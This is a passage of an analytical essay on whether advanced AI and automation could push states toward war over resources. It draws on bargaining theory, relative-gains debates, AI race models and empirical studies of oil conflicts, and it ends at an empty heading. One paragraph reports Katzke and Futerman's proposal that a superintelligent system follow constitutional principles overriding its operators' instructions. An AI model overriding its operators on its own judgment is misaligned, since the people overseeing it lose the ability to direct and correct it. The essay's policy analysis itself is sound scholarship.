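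The example depends on many parties pooling their resources. When two equally rich states do so, each can enjoy only twice as much, so they gain only if they value the shared good more than half as much as the private one. Rivals with opposed religions or ideologies may have no shared good they value that much.

Drexler's model also assumes that half is the natural peaceful share. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests that compromises instead reflect each side's chance of winning an all-or-nothing fight. A state with a 70% chance of winning 1,000 would then get 700. If its utility is linear, it values the deal and the gamble equally, so its only reason to prefer the deal is that fighting would use up or destroy resources. If its utility is logarithmic, it also has reason to avoid the risk of ending up with very little.

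### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

States may also care about relative gains. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) argues that a state will turn down an agreement that makes it much richer if it expects its partner to gain more, because the partner could later use that advantage against it.

Grieco expresses this as V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the gap matters. Lieshout (1992) points out in *Neo-institutional realism* that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's verbal claim. If k is 0.7, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 still has a net gain of 0.5. Lieshout adds that a state may accept a very lopsided alliance if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

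To apply the formula to Drexler's model, suppose a state with half of today's total would get 40% of the enlarged one. With 50% growth, it gains 0.1 of today's total and its rival gains 0.4, so it refuses if k is above one third. With thousandfold growth, it refuses only if k is above about 2. Further growth barely raises this threshold, which never exceeds 2, because the gap between the two states' gains grows almost in proportion to the first state's gain.

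A state that cared only about its share would be even harder to satisfy. If a failed war stopped growth for both sides, each would still have half, so the state would have lost nothing it cared about. Fast growth doesn't deter such a state unless its rival would keep growing after the war.

How many states care about relative gains depends partly on their circumstances. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explains this concern by the constraints states face instead of assuming it as a preference. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains plainly how, in this approach, the concern depends on things like whether attack is easier than defense. Canada doesn't block trade with the United States whenever the Americans gain more, because it doesn't expect them to use the extra wealth to invade. It might block such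 trade if it expected an invasion.

Drexler's answer to relative gains is therefore mainly a claim about weapons. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* holds that defenses could become strong enough that even an actor with far more resources would not threaten another. The talk adds that these systems would have to be truly defensive, because weapons built for protection often look like preparations for attack. Drexler says the claim needs more investigation. It is so far the weakest part of the argument, because the robot factories that would produce the abundance could also produce drones.

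A state can respond to a richer rival by arming instead of refusing to trade. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argues that trade leaves the state better off as long as it doesn't have to spend its whole gain on arms. For example, trade might bring the state 10 and its rival 20. If the rival spends 5 on weapons, the state can match that and keep 5. With these numbers, the state loses from trade only if the rival spends more than half of its gain on weapons.

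Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, find that a large country may still refuse to trade with a much smaller rival, especially when future conflict is likely. The historical evidence they review is mixed. Britain, for example, kept trading with Germany before 1914 because its government believed Britain gained substantially, even if Germany gained more.

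*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) shows that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states much more than among many. If one of ten competing states refuses a good deal with another, it keeps pace with that state but falls behind any of the other eight that accept such deals. Drexler's model has only two actors, which makes it the hardest case for cooperation, but a world dominated by two AI powers would look a lot like it.

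### Outgrowing everyone without force

In Drexler's model, the total grows while the shares stay open to negotiation, but growth itself could decide the shares. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country leading in AI might come to produce over 99% of world output without attacking anyone. The essay is explicitly speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily.

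When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects growth to speed up, because an automated economy can turn its output into more AI systems and robots, which produce more output. Most economists, as the essay notes, don't expect a significant acceleration. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both follow the same growth path, 14 years apart, and eventually double every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

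The essay's formula for output is

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. It implies that an economy's growth rate is k times its size. Suppose a leader starts at 60 and grows 6% a year, and the rest of the world starts at 40 and grows 4%. After 10 years, the leader has 69% of the total. After 15 years it has 86%, and after 16 and a half years 98%. Shortly after that, the formula gives infinite output, so it can't describe the later stages literally, but it shows how late and how suddenly the gap would open.

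Trade is the first obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so if the United States, with about 25% of world output, stopped trading with the others, the other 75% could outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to start with. Davidson thinks the US could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would give the US about 70%. The comparison is weak, because Britain rose only from 1% to 8%, took four centuries, and conquered a good part of the world along the way. A bloc is more realistic, since the US and its main allies already produce about half of world output.

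The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The US, for example, would have to replace ASML's lithography machines. Davidson replies that a leader could separate its economy gradually, or accept a temporary loss. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share, and at one doubling a year it would regain its earlier output in about 19 months. But the leader might lose more than the others. If its output fell from 60 to 20 while theirs fell only from 40 to 27, it would no longer be ahead.

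Davidson finds the third objection, copying, the most convincing. Japan and China grew faster than the US for decades partly by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, German manufacturers build advanced robots in Germany. To stop the technology from spreading, the US government would have to block many of these companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a bloc that extended today's chip export controls or by a small group that had seized power.

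How well copying works depends on its speed. A follower that is always six months behind has about 71% of the leader's output if economies double every year, but less than 2% if they double every month. Followers with good AI could copy faster, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they can buy or build it.

The last objection is that the winners would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off. Davidson seems too confident about shared ideology, because allies have often fallen out once their common enemy was gone.

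A company is less likely than a state to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Its equipment would have to double every month for it to overtake everyone else in nine months, which Davidson considers unlikely but possible. Its own government would also have to choose not to intervene, despite having strong security reasons to do so.

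### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country able to collect the rest could increase its energy supply about a billionfold, so Davidson treats space as a second way to outgrow the rest of the world. Getting there first would help only if the country could then keep others out. If each country claimed resources in proportion to its output, one with 60% of the world economy would get 60% of the solar system's resources, and its share wouldn't change.

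Even proportional claims could make a temporary lead permanent. Technology will presumably reach physical limits at some point, and the leader would then stop improving, which would otherwise let followers catch up. But if the leader had already claimed 90% of the solar system, followers would have too little energy and material left to catch up.

A billionfold expansion lowers the risk of failure that a state with logarithmic utility would accept in a grab from 8% to about 3%, if failure leaves it with its original half, but the limit stays at 44% for a state with linear utility. Space therefore strengthens Drexler's argument only for states that would be content with a small part of space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory there, but no court could make a dominant power comply, so these enormous resources would be insecure.

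### How being outgrown could be a reason to act

In Davidson's scenario, the countries left behind still get richer. In the example above, the rest of the world grows from 40 to 100 over 15 years. A country that cared only about its citizens' consumption might accept this.

The danger is what the leader could do later. If arms are proportional to output and the standard contest formula applies with m equal to 1, the rest of the world has a 40% chance of winning a war at the start, 14% after 15 years and 2% after 16.5 years. Governments that expect this have a reason to start a preventive war before their chances fall. They could also take milder measures, such as forming a rival bloc, withholding essential machines, stealing technology or sabotaging data centers.

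Drexler's model gives the same warning once the peaceful share is no longer half. Call that share s. With logarithmic utility, and if failure leaves the state with its original half, the limit becomes

q < ln(0.9 ÷ s) ÷ ln(1.8g)

Suppose a state holds half of all resources today and the total grows a thousandfold. If it expects to keep half, it will fight only if the risk of failure is 8% or less. If it expects to end up with 1%, it will accept a 60% risk, even though peace would make it 20 times richer. It would still accept 46% if failure also meant losing nine tenths of what it has today. Fast growth therefore discourages fighting when each side is confident of getting a good share of it, but can encourage fighting when one side expects a very small share.

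Nuclear deterrence reduces this pressure, because it doesn't depend on the size of a state's economy. Russia can deter the United States with an economy less than a tenth the size. States without nuclear protection have more to fear from falling behind.

The spread of technology would also reassure other countries, because the copying that makes it hard for one country to outgrow the world also lets the others expect a share of the growth. A leader that blocks copying protects its advantage but gives its rivals a stronger reason to act before the gap becomes too wide.

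## Why rational actors may fight when a deal would serve both

A state that expects to fall behind may want to attack while it still can, but its rival has good reason to talk it out of attacking. War would destroy lives, weapons and factories on both sides, and they could share what they saved by settling first. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) points out that many explanations of war leave this out. They explain why a government might gain from fighting, but not why the two sides failed to find a settlement that both preferred.

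### The deals that beat war

Suppose states A and B dispute a resource worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. On average, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If a deal gives A a share x and B the rest, both do better than by fighting as long as

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

These shares form the bargaining range, the peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is the total cost of the war. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. They have equal chances of winning, and each would pay $20 to fight. War is worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

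If A instead had an 80% chance of winning, it would need more than $60 and might get nearly all of the $100. In this model, weak states may therefore hand over most of their resources without a fight.

Automated armies could narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If robots cut the cost of fighting from $20 to $5 a side, only splits that gave each side between $45 and $55 would still beat war for both. Lindsay (2024) makes this argument in *The More Dismal Science* but doubts that automated war would be cheap. In Ukraine both armies use drones, and the war is still a costly contest of endurance. Even a narrow range contains some deals, so cheap war isn't enough to cause a conflict, but it leaves less room for error.

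### Private information

The range disappears if both sides are too confident. If each were sure of winning the $100, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split could satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information would make the same estimate, so they can disagree like this only if at least one side knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

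Honest disclosure can also be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia refused to make real concessions because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan knew much more about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining Japan's war plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

Uncertainty about costs can have the same effect as uncertainty about strength. Suppose A has an even chance of winning and fighting would cost it 0.1. It knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. A can safely demand half the prize. A larger demand gains A more if B accepts but makes war more likely. By Fearon's formula, A does best by demanding 0.65, which carries a 37.5% risk of war. B could announce that its costs are low, but it would say so whatever they were, and Fearon proves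 that in this model such announcements don't change A's demand or the risk of war.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. On his account, whether a dispute that meets those conditions leads to war is a matter of chance, so we cannot explain why one particular dispute did.

Better intelligence could remove the risk but leave B worse off. If A learned that B's cost was between 0.3 and 0.4, it would demand 0.8, and B would always accept. B would then get 0.2 instead of the 0.35 it got under the earlier demand. A state that would suffer badly in a war therefore has reason to keep inspectors out, even if inspections would make war less likely.

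AI gives states more to hide. A satellite can photograph tanks and data centers but not the abilities of the software inside them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. Two governments could easily disagree about which was stronger. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already disabled some of its weapons.

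Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds that a benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and that there is no record of past wars to learn from. Goldstein is concerned with war between AI systems and people, who might interpret the same evidence very differently. That difficulty should be smaller between two states with similar AI, since their systems would tend to draw similar conclusions from shared data, though it would still be hard to measure each side's chance of winning.

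Lindsay describes two ways automated forces make it harder for a state to show strength. Many of their advantages depend on secrecy and surprise, so a state that demonstrates them helps its rival prepare. Using robots is also weak evidence of how much a government is willing to suffer. A government that sends soldiers accepts that some may die, but one that sends drones may do so because it would give up after its first casualties. An opponent may then look for a way to test the government's resolve. Lindsay cites evidence that militants in Pakistan responded to drone strikes with more attacks on civilians.

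Firms face a milder version of the problem. Companies in a lawsuit could save legal fees by settling, yet some go to trial. Fearon notes that economists also explain these trials by each side's private information about the strength of its case.

### Sudden shifts in power

Two sides that agree about their chances of winning can still fight because of a commitment problem, in which they fail to reach a deal because one side will later have reason to break it. Suppose a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow. Each side loses 0.1 in any war, and a war today settles who gets the prize on both days. D would win with probability 0.9 today but only 0.2 tomorrow.

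If D fights now, it gets 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. If D keeps the peace, R can give it at most all of today's prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow, fighting will be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to D, so R will offer it 0.1. Peace therefore gives D at most 1.1, so D attacks.

If D attacks, R gets only 0.1 on average, so R would rather promise D all of today's prize and 0.75 of tomorrow's. D would prefer that too, since it would get 1.75. But once R is strong, it has no reason to hand over the 0.75, and D knows this. If D's chance of winning tomorrow were 0.85, it could get the 0.75 just by threatening to fight, and there would be no war.

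The danger of fighting grows with the number of later periods at stake. The right-hand columns of the table show the same dispute with ten later periods instead of one. D's chance changes once and then stays the same.

| D's chance of winning from tomorrow | War now, one later period | Peace, one later period | War now, ten later periods | Peace, ten later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
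| 0.85 | 1.7 | 1.75 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

With ten later periods, even a fall from 0.9 to 0.85 leads to war, because one period's prize is too small to make up for ten periods of worse terms. A government that thinks the lead in AI will fix its position for decades is in this situation. In the top row, D would hold back only if the war did it at least 8.9 in damage, compared with a total prize of 11. A nuclear war would probably do that much damage, but a war against a weak neighbor would not.

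Fearon explains that a declining state like D attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it considerable bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. In the resource-war model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the importer and the exporter also face commitment problems.

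Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to shift power. Developers can predictably improve models by using more data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI can speed up its own development. Goldstein worries most about the sudden jumps, because rational rivals can usually adjust to gradual change by renegotiating. A fast shift also leaves the declining side little time to build its forces or find allies. In Davidson's growth argument, the rest of the world would face such a shift when its chance of winning collapsed.

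Rendall and colleagues doubt that this reasoning would soon lead to a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. It's also unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. In Fearon's model, one way out is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. If R supplied D with enough chips to keep D's chance at 0.85, R would end up with 0.25 instead of 0.1.

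A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, whoever attacks first wins it 70% of the time, and war does 0.1 worth of damage to each side. Either side can expect 0.6 from attacking first, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. If the damage were 0.3 each, attacking first would yield only 0.4, and an equal split would be stable. A cyberattack able to ground an enemy's drones could create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever caused a war by itself, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

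### Prizes that are hard to divide

Fearon argues that even when a prize seems impossible to share, such as a throne or a holy site, one side can usually compensate the other with money or a concession on a different issue. He therefore considers indivisibility a weak explanation for war. The parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Most resources are easier to divide than a throne, since states can split ore by the tonne and electricity by the hour.

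A deal is harder to reach when the disputed prize would make its owner stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands from Finland to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. The islands could have been divided, but Finland couldn't trust a Soviet promise to demand nothing further.

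A chip factory could be a prize of this kind, since its output could go into weapons that help its new owner take the next factory. A lithium mine is less dangerous to share because its owner can sell the ore in small shipments and stop if the buyer becomes threatening. When an asset affects the balance of power, selling its output is therefore safer than handing over the asset. That doesn't help if the output itself, such as a large stock of advanced chips, shifts the balance.

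### Whether AI could make deals easier

AI could also remove some of these obstacles. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could help monitor arms control agreements, make fewer emotional misjudgments than human leaders, and let countries make binding commitments.

Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing secrets that would help an attacker. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms control to this trade-off. An AI inspector might ease the trade-off by examining a data center's records, reporting only whether the owner had complied, and then deleting everything it had seen. Each side would first need to be confident that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

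Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Their reasoning is less convincing for an AI-driven state. If the same data centers run its mines, factories and army, inspectors would have trouble telling these uses apart and would learn a great deal about the state while trying.

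Faster negotiation should help most in disputes over things that are hard to divide. AI agents could compare thousands of packages that combine, for example, a border change with water rights and a discount on electricity, and might find one that human diplomats would miss. They could also renegotiate every week as the balance of power changed. But faster negotiation doesn't give either side a reason to reveal the truth or keep its promises.

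Commitments could matter more. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AI agents that each choose a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if talks fail. Each agent can verify the other's choice. One program might demand everything if it can prove the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if the two disagree. Such commitments can depend on what the other side does, so an agent isn't limited to giving in or sticking to a fixed demand.

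If R's government could lock itself into a program that gave D 0.75 tomorrow, D would have no reason to attack. AI can make such a promise easier to inspect, but R's government owns the computers and could switch off the program once it was strong. To prevent this, D or a third party would have to control something R needed, such as the keys to its power grid, and R would be reluctant to hand that over.

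Commitments that can't be broken are also dangerous. One agent may lock in a demand for 50% of a resource while the other locks in a demand for 70%, and both then have to carry out their threats. Each has an incentive to commit first so that the other has to adapt. An agent may also refuse to find out what its rival has committed to, so that the rival can't gain by committing early. If both do this, they may discover too late that their demands are incompatible.

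A clause that reopens talks when demands conflict would reduce this risk. A commenter on the essay suggests proportional punishment. In the commenter's example, both sides insist on 51%, and each destroys some of the other's share according to how far it falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, which wastes 6% of the prize but avoids all-out war. Both solutions require the two sides to design their commitments before a crisis.

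### Leaders who do not pay for wars

Fearon treats each state as a single actor, but a leader may collect the gains from a war while others bear the losses. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli modeled this in 2007. In their model, a leader has a "political bias" if the ratio of what the leader could gain from a war to what the leader has at risk differs from the same ratio for the whole country. When neither leader is biased and the two sides can enforce a treaty, some payment can always prevent war. With enough bias, there may be no such payment.

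In the $100 dispute, suppose A's leader would keep 30% of whatever a war won and bear 5% of its cost. War is worth $14 to the leader (0.3 × $50 − 0.05 × $20). If the leader would also keep 30% of A's share in a deal, the leader would accept a deal only if A got at least $47, compared with $30 if the leader cared about the whole country. A deal is still possible, because B would let A have up to $70. But if parliament controlled the income from treaties and the leader kept only 15% of it, A's share would have to be at least $93, and B would rather fight.

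Robot armies could spare soldiers' lives, but they could also remove a check on leaders, because human soldiers sometimes refuse to fight. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. They argue that such a system should follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

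Governments that live on oil need little tax from their citizens, so they have less reason to educate them or give them a say. A government that lived on taxes from data centers and automated factories could be in the same position, and a war that disrupted its citizens' work would hardly affect its budget. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but Norway already had strong institutions.

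Such a government would be more vulnerable in one respect, because its income would depend on power plants, data centers and factories that an enemy could hit on the first day of a war, and the leaders themselves would feel the loss. Automation could therefore make leaders less afraid of their own public but no less afraid of a capable enemy, so their restraint would weaken most toward states that couldn't strike back.

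### Models of a race to superintelligence

People who want their country to be the first to build superintelligence often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma instead. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state therefore does best by doing what its rival does. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will hold back too.

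Those racing to build superintelligence assume it would bring a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this might attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would also be a disaster for its builder as well as for others.

A state may still race if it doesn't trust its rival. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. A verified agreement that lowered the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

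Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before pausing would be in a state's own interest. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and losing control harms both states. They express that harm as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states.

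| Situation | Harm needed for a mutual pause to be stable | Harm needed for each to pause even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, but luck matters twice as much | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they estimate the harm at below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Sharing the benefits and greater uncertainty about who would win both make a pause easier to sustain. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman likewise found, using an earlier model, that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. Inspections that confirm a pause may therefore be safer than inspections that also reveal who is ahead.

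When one state has a large lead, it may pause while its rival keeps racing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and the loser gets nothing. The leader pauses once it estimates the harm at more than about 1.4, but the follower races until its own estimate exceeds 3.6. The leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which makes racing more tempting for the follower.

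Roussel and colleagues point to expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states are taking the danger more seriously. These signs don't show whether any government estimates the harm to be above the thresholds. The model also has only two states, which choose once and agree on how bad a loss of control would be. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would race no matter how worried the other was.

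In these models, self-interested actors hold back because a danger threatens both sides. A contest over a copper deposit usually poses no such shared danger, because the loser bears most of the damage. The closest parallel to the models is a dispute between nuclear powers.

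## How often states have fought over land and resources

Bargaining models explain how a dispute over a copper deposit could end in war, but not how often that happens. Researchers who have counted real cases seem to disagree. Statistical studies find more fighting between neighbors when one has oil near the border, while studies of individual wars find that states almost never start a major war to get oil.

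### Oil near a border

*The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2013) uses the distance between oil fields and borders to test whether states fight to capture oil. If they do, they should fight more when oil lies close to a border, because an army advancing on a field farther away has longer supply lines and gives the defender more chances to stop it. Comparing countries with and without oil would be a weaker test, because oil also pays for weapons, regardless of where it is.

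The study covers 606 pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other across water. For each pair and year, the researchers measured the distance from the nearest oil or gas field to the other country and recorded whether either side used military force, ranging from a blockade or border clash to a full war. In the main data, from 1946 to 2001, at least one side used force in 5.7% of cases.

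They then compared each country's relations with its different neighbors, so a country that is aggressive toward everyone doesn't distort the result. They also adjusted for wealth, military strength, democracy, trade and alliances.

| Where the oil is | Estimated chance of military conflict in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1% |
| One country has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
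| One country has oil, very far from the border | about the same as with no oil |
| Both have oil, one right at the border and the other very far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at the same moderate distance | 4.1% |

By their formula, the 11.6% risk falls to about 6% if the field is 100 kilometers from the border and to under 4% at 200 kilometers. They argue that a field closer to the border increases the neighbor's incentive to attack more than it reduces the owner's. If both countries have oil at similar distances from the border, each could lose oil in a war as well as gain it.

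The result holds when the analysis includes only oil discovered after the border was in place, so it cannot be explained by governments drawing the border around the oil. It also holds without Israel, and without fields that straddle a border. It is much weaker when the analysis compares each pair of countries only with itself before and after a discovery. Most estimates then point the same way but are no longer statistically significant, because there are too few discoveries. Some of the pattern could therefore come from old disputes over regions that happen to contain oil.

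Distance protects a resource deposit only while sending forces that far is expensive. *Going the Distance* (Markowitz, 2013) used records of military disputes from 1870 to 2000 and found that states send forces more often and farther as doing so gets cheaper or as they grow wealthier. Autonomous ships and supply convoys could reduce the cost further, so a mine 500 kilometers inside a country might become as tempting a target as one near the border is today.

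### Why few wars count as oil wars

*The Oil Wars Myth* (Meierding 2020) concludes that countries do not launch major conflicts to get oil. The book examines what the leaders in each conflict were trying to achieve. Meierding's summary, *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (2020), counts 180 clashes between 1912 and 2010 over territory that had, or was thought to have, oil or gas. These ranged from fighter jets briefly crossing a border to the two world wars.

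Meierding finds no "classic oil war", a severe conflict that a country started to obtain oil, among the conflicts she studied. About 20 were "oil spats", brief and mostly nonfatal confrontations over oil that did not escalate. They usually involved countries that were already hostile, such as Greece and Turkey. Armies also targeted oil during wars that had begun for other reasons. For example, British troops took the province of Mosul at the end of the First World War, and Germany invaded the Caucasus in the Second.

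Meierding gives four reasons why states hold back from seizing oil by force. An attacker has to pay for the invasion, which may wreck the wells. It then has to pay for the occupation. Other countries may respond with sanctions or force. Finally, the foreign companies that many countries rely on to finance and run their oil industry may refuse to work in conquered territory.

An occupier with its own automated machines and engineering software could manage without foreign oil companies and might need fewer soldiers. Other governments would still have the same reasons to retaliate, because they care about who controls the oil, not who operates the wells.

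Most of the disagreement with the statistical work comes from counting different things. Caselli and colleagues use data in which smaller uses of force are 13 times as common as wars, and they don't ask why each conflict started. Suppose two countries quarrel over a border region out of national pride, and oil makes both a little less willing to back down. The statistics would show that oil leads to more clashes, while someone studying the leaders' motives would still attribute the quarrel to pride, and both findings can be right.

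Oil can also lead to war when states aren't fighting to possess it. Colgan (2013), in *Fueling the Fire*, agrees that the threat of wars to possess oil is often exaggerated, but links between a quarter and a half of interstate wars since 1973 to oil in at least one of eight ways. One way is through the governments that oil income supports. Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, reports that oil exporters get into military disputes much more often than other states, and argues that exporters with revolutionary governments are especially likely to do so.

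Researchers still disagree about whether oil causes major wars. Caselli and colleagues estimate that a pair of countries has a 2.6% chance of war each year if only one has oil and it lies at the border, compared with 0.4% for an average pair. Meierding says oil has never caused a major conflict. The statistical estimate rests on few wars, but motives are also hard to establish, because leaders rarely admit to greed and most wars have several causes. The evidence that oil aggravates disputes is much stronger than the evidence that it is a sufficient reason for war. If minerals have the same effect, a rise in their value would be most dangerous where states already dispute a border.

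### Small seizures since 1945

Earlier studies concluded that territorial conquest declined sharply after 1945 and almost ended after 1975, because states had come to accept that borders should not change by force. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected more complete data and found this decline only in attempts to conquer whole states. Attempts to take part of a state remained far more common than researchers had thought. Before 1945, states seeking territory often started a war and then occupied large areas. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it. Altman's later book *Taking Territory* also describes small, targeted seizures as a persistent practice, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

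These seizures are weak evidence that states fight for resources. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) finds that neither the material value of the land nor its ethnic makeup explains much about which disputes escalate. Altman and Lee argue that the people involved often take territory to be seen taking it, and that many attempts start with officers who hope to advance their careers.

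That motive depends on human officers, so it might fade in a force that AI systems run, unless their developers reward them for boldness. But drones could make small seizures easier. A state could occupy an islet or a remote mine without risking soldiers, and its government might expect the owner to accept the loss rather than start a war. If AI makes minerals more valuable, states are more likely to seize small sites like these than to attempt a conquest on the scale of the Mexico example.

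### States that live on income from land

The studies discussed so far examine whether valuable land attracts fighting, while Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019), in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, examine which states want it. They argue that what a state produces influences what it tries to take. A state that depends on farmland, oil or minerals for its income can become richer by acquiring more land, while one that depends on manufacturing or services gains less from land and more from reaching customers and suppliers abroad.

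One explanation for why states fight over territory depends on how much they rely on land rents, the income they get from controlling land and its resources. Reliance here means the share of a state's income that comes from land rents, not the amount. Suppose two countries each get 40 a year from land, but one has a total income of 100 and the other 1,000. Conquering a province that brought in another 10 would raise the first country's income by 10% but the second's by only 1%. The second country therefore has much less reason to fight for more land, even though its existing land is just as valuable.

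Markowitz and colleagues predicted that states that rely less on land would be less likely to fight over territory, and that they would invest more in forces that can operate far from home and send them greater distances. The data support both predictions, even after adjusting for democracy, economic development, military threats and geography. Adjusting for development is important, since rich states might fight less over land simply because they are rich. The researchers found that the source of a state's income matters as well as its level.

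A follow-up study, *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020), introduces a measure of "land orientation", or dependence on land rents, that covers 200 years. Land orientation predicts military competition over territory in both democracies and autocracies, across 160 versions of the statistical analysis. The result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of method, but the versions aren't independent tests because they all draw on the same history. The share of land-oriented states has fallen around the world, which may help explain why large conquests became rarer.

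Arctic sea ice shrank to a record low in 2007, exposing oil and gas that had been out of reach and giving several states the same opportunity at the same time. *Perils of Plenty*, a book by Markowitz, finds that under certain conditions resource-rich states try hardest to control new resources, contrary to the usual expectation that resource-poor states would. Russia and Norway, which both relied heavily on oil and gas income, greatly increased their military presence in the region. *Arctic Shock* (Markowitz, 2023) used the same event to test the theory again.

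States can want the same resource without fighting over it. In 2010, Russia and Norway signed a treaty that ended a dispute of about 40 years by splitting a large area of the Barents Sea roughly in half. Both had armed to protect their claims but preferred a settlement.

It is less clear who would attack whom. Markowitz's theory implies that the attackers would be states that already depend on resource income. But Caselli and colleagues find that oil-rich countries are less likely than their neighbors to attack or to demand changes to the status quo, especially when their own oil is close to the border. Both could be true if depending on oil income makes a state want more oil, but having oil near a particular neighbor makes it cautious toward that neighbor. An AI-driven state with rich mines might therefore be aggressive in distant waters and cautious near its own borders, though nobody has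 tested that combination directly.

### Whether AI could reverse the finding

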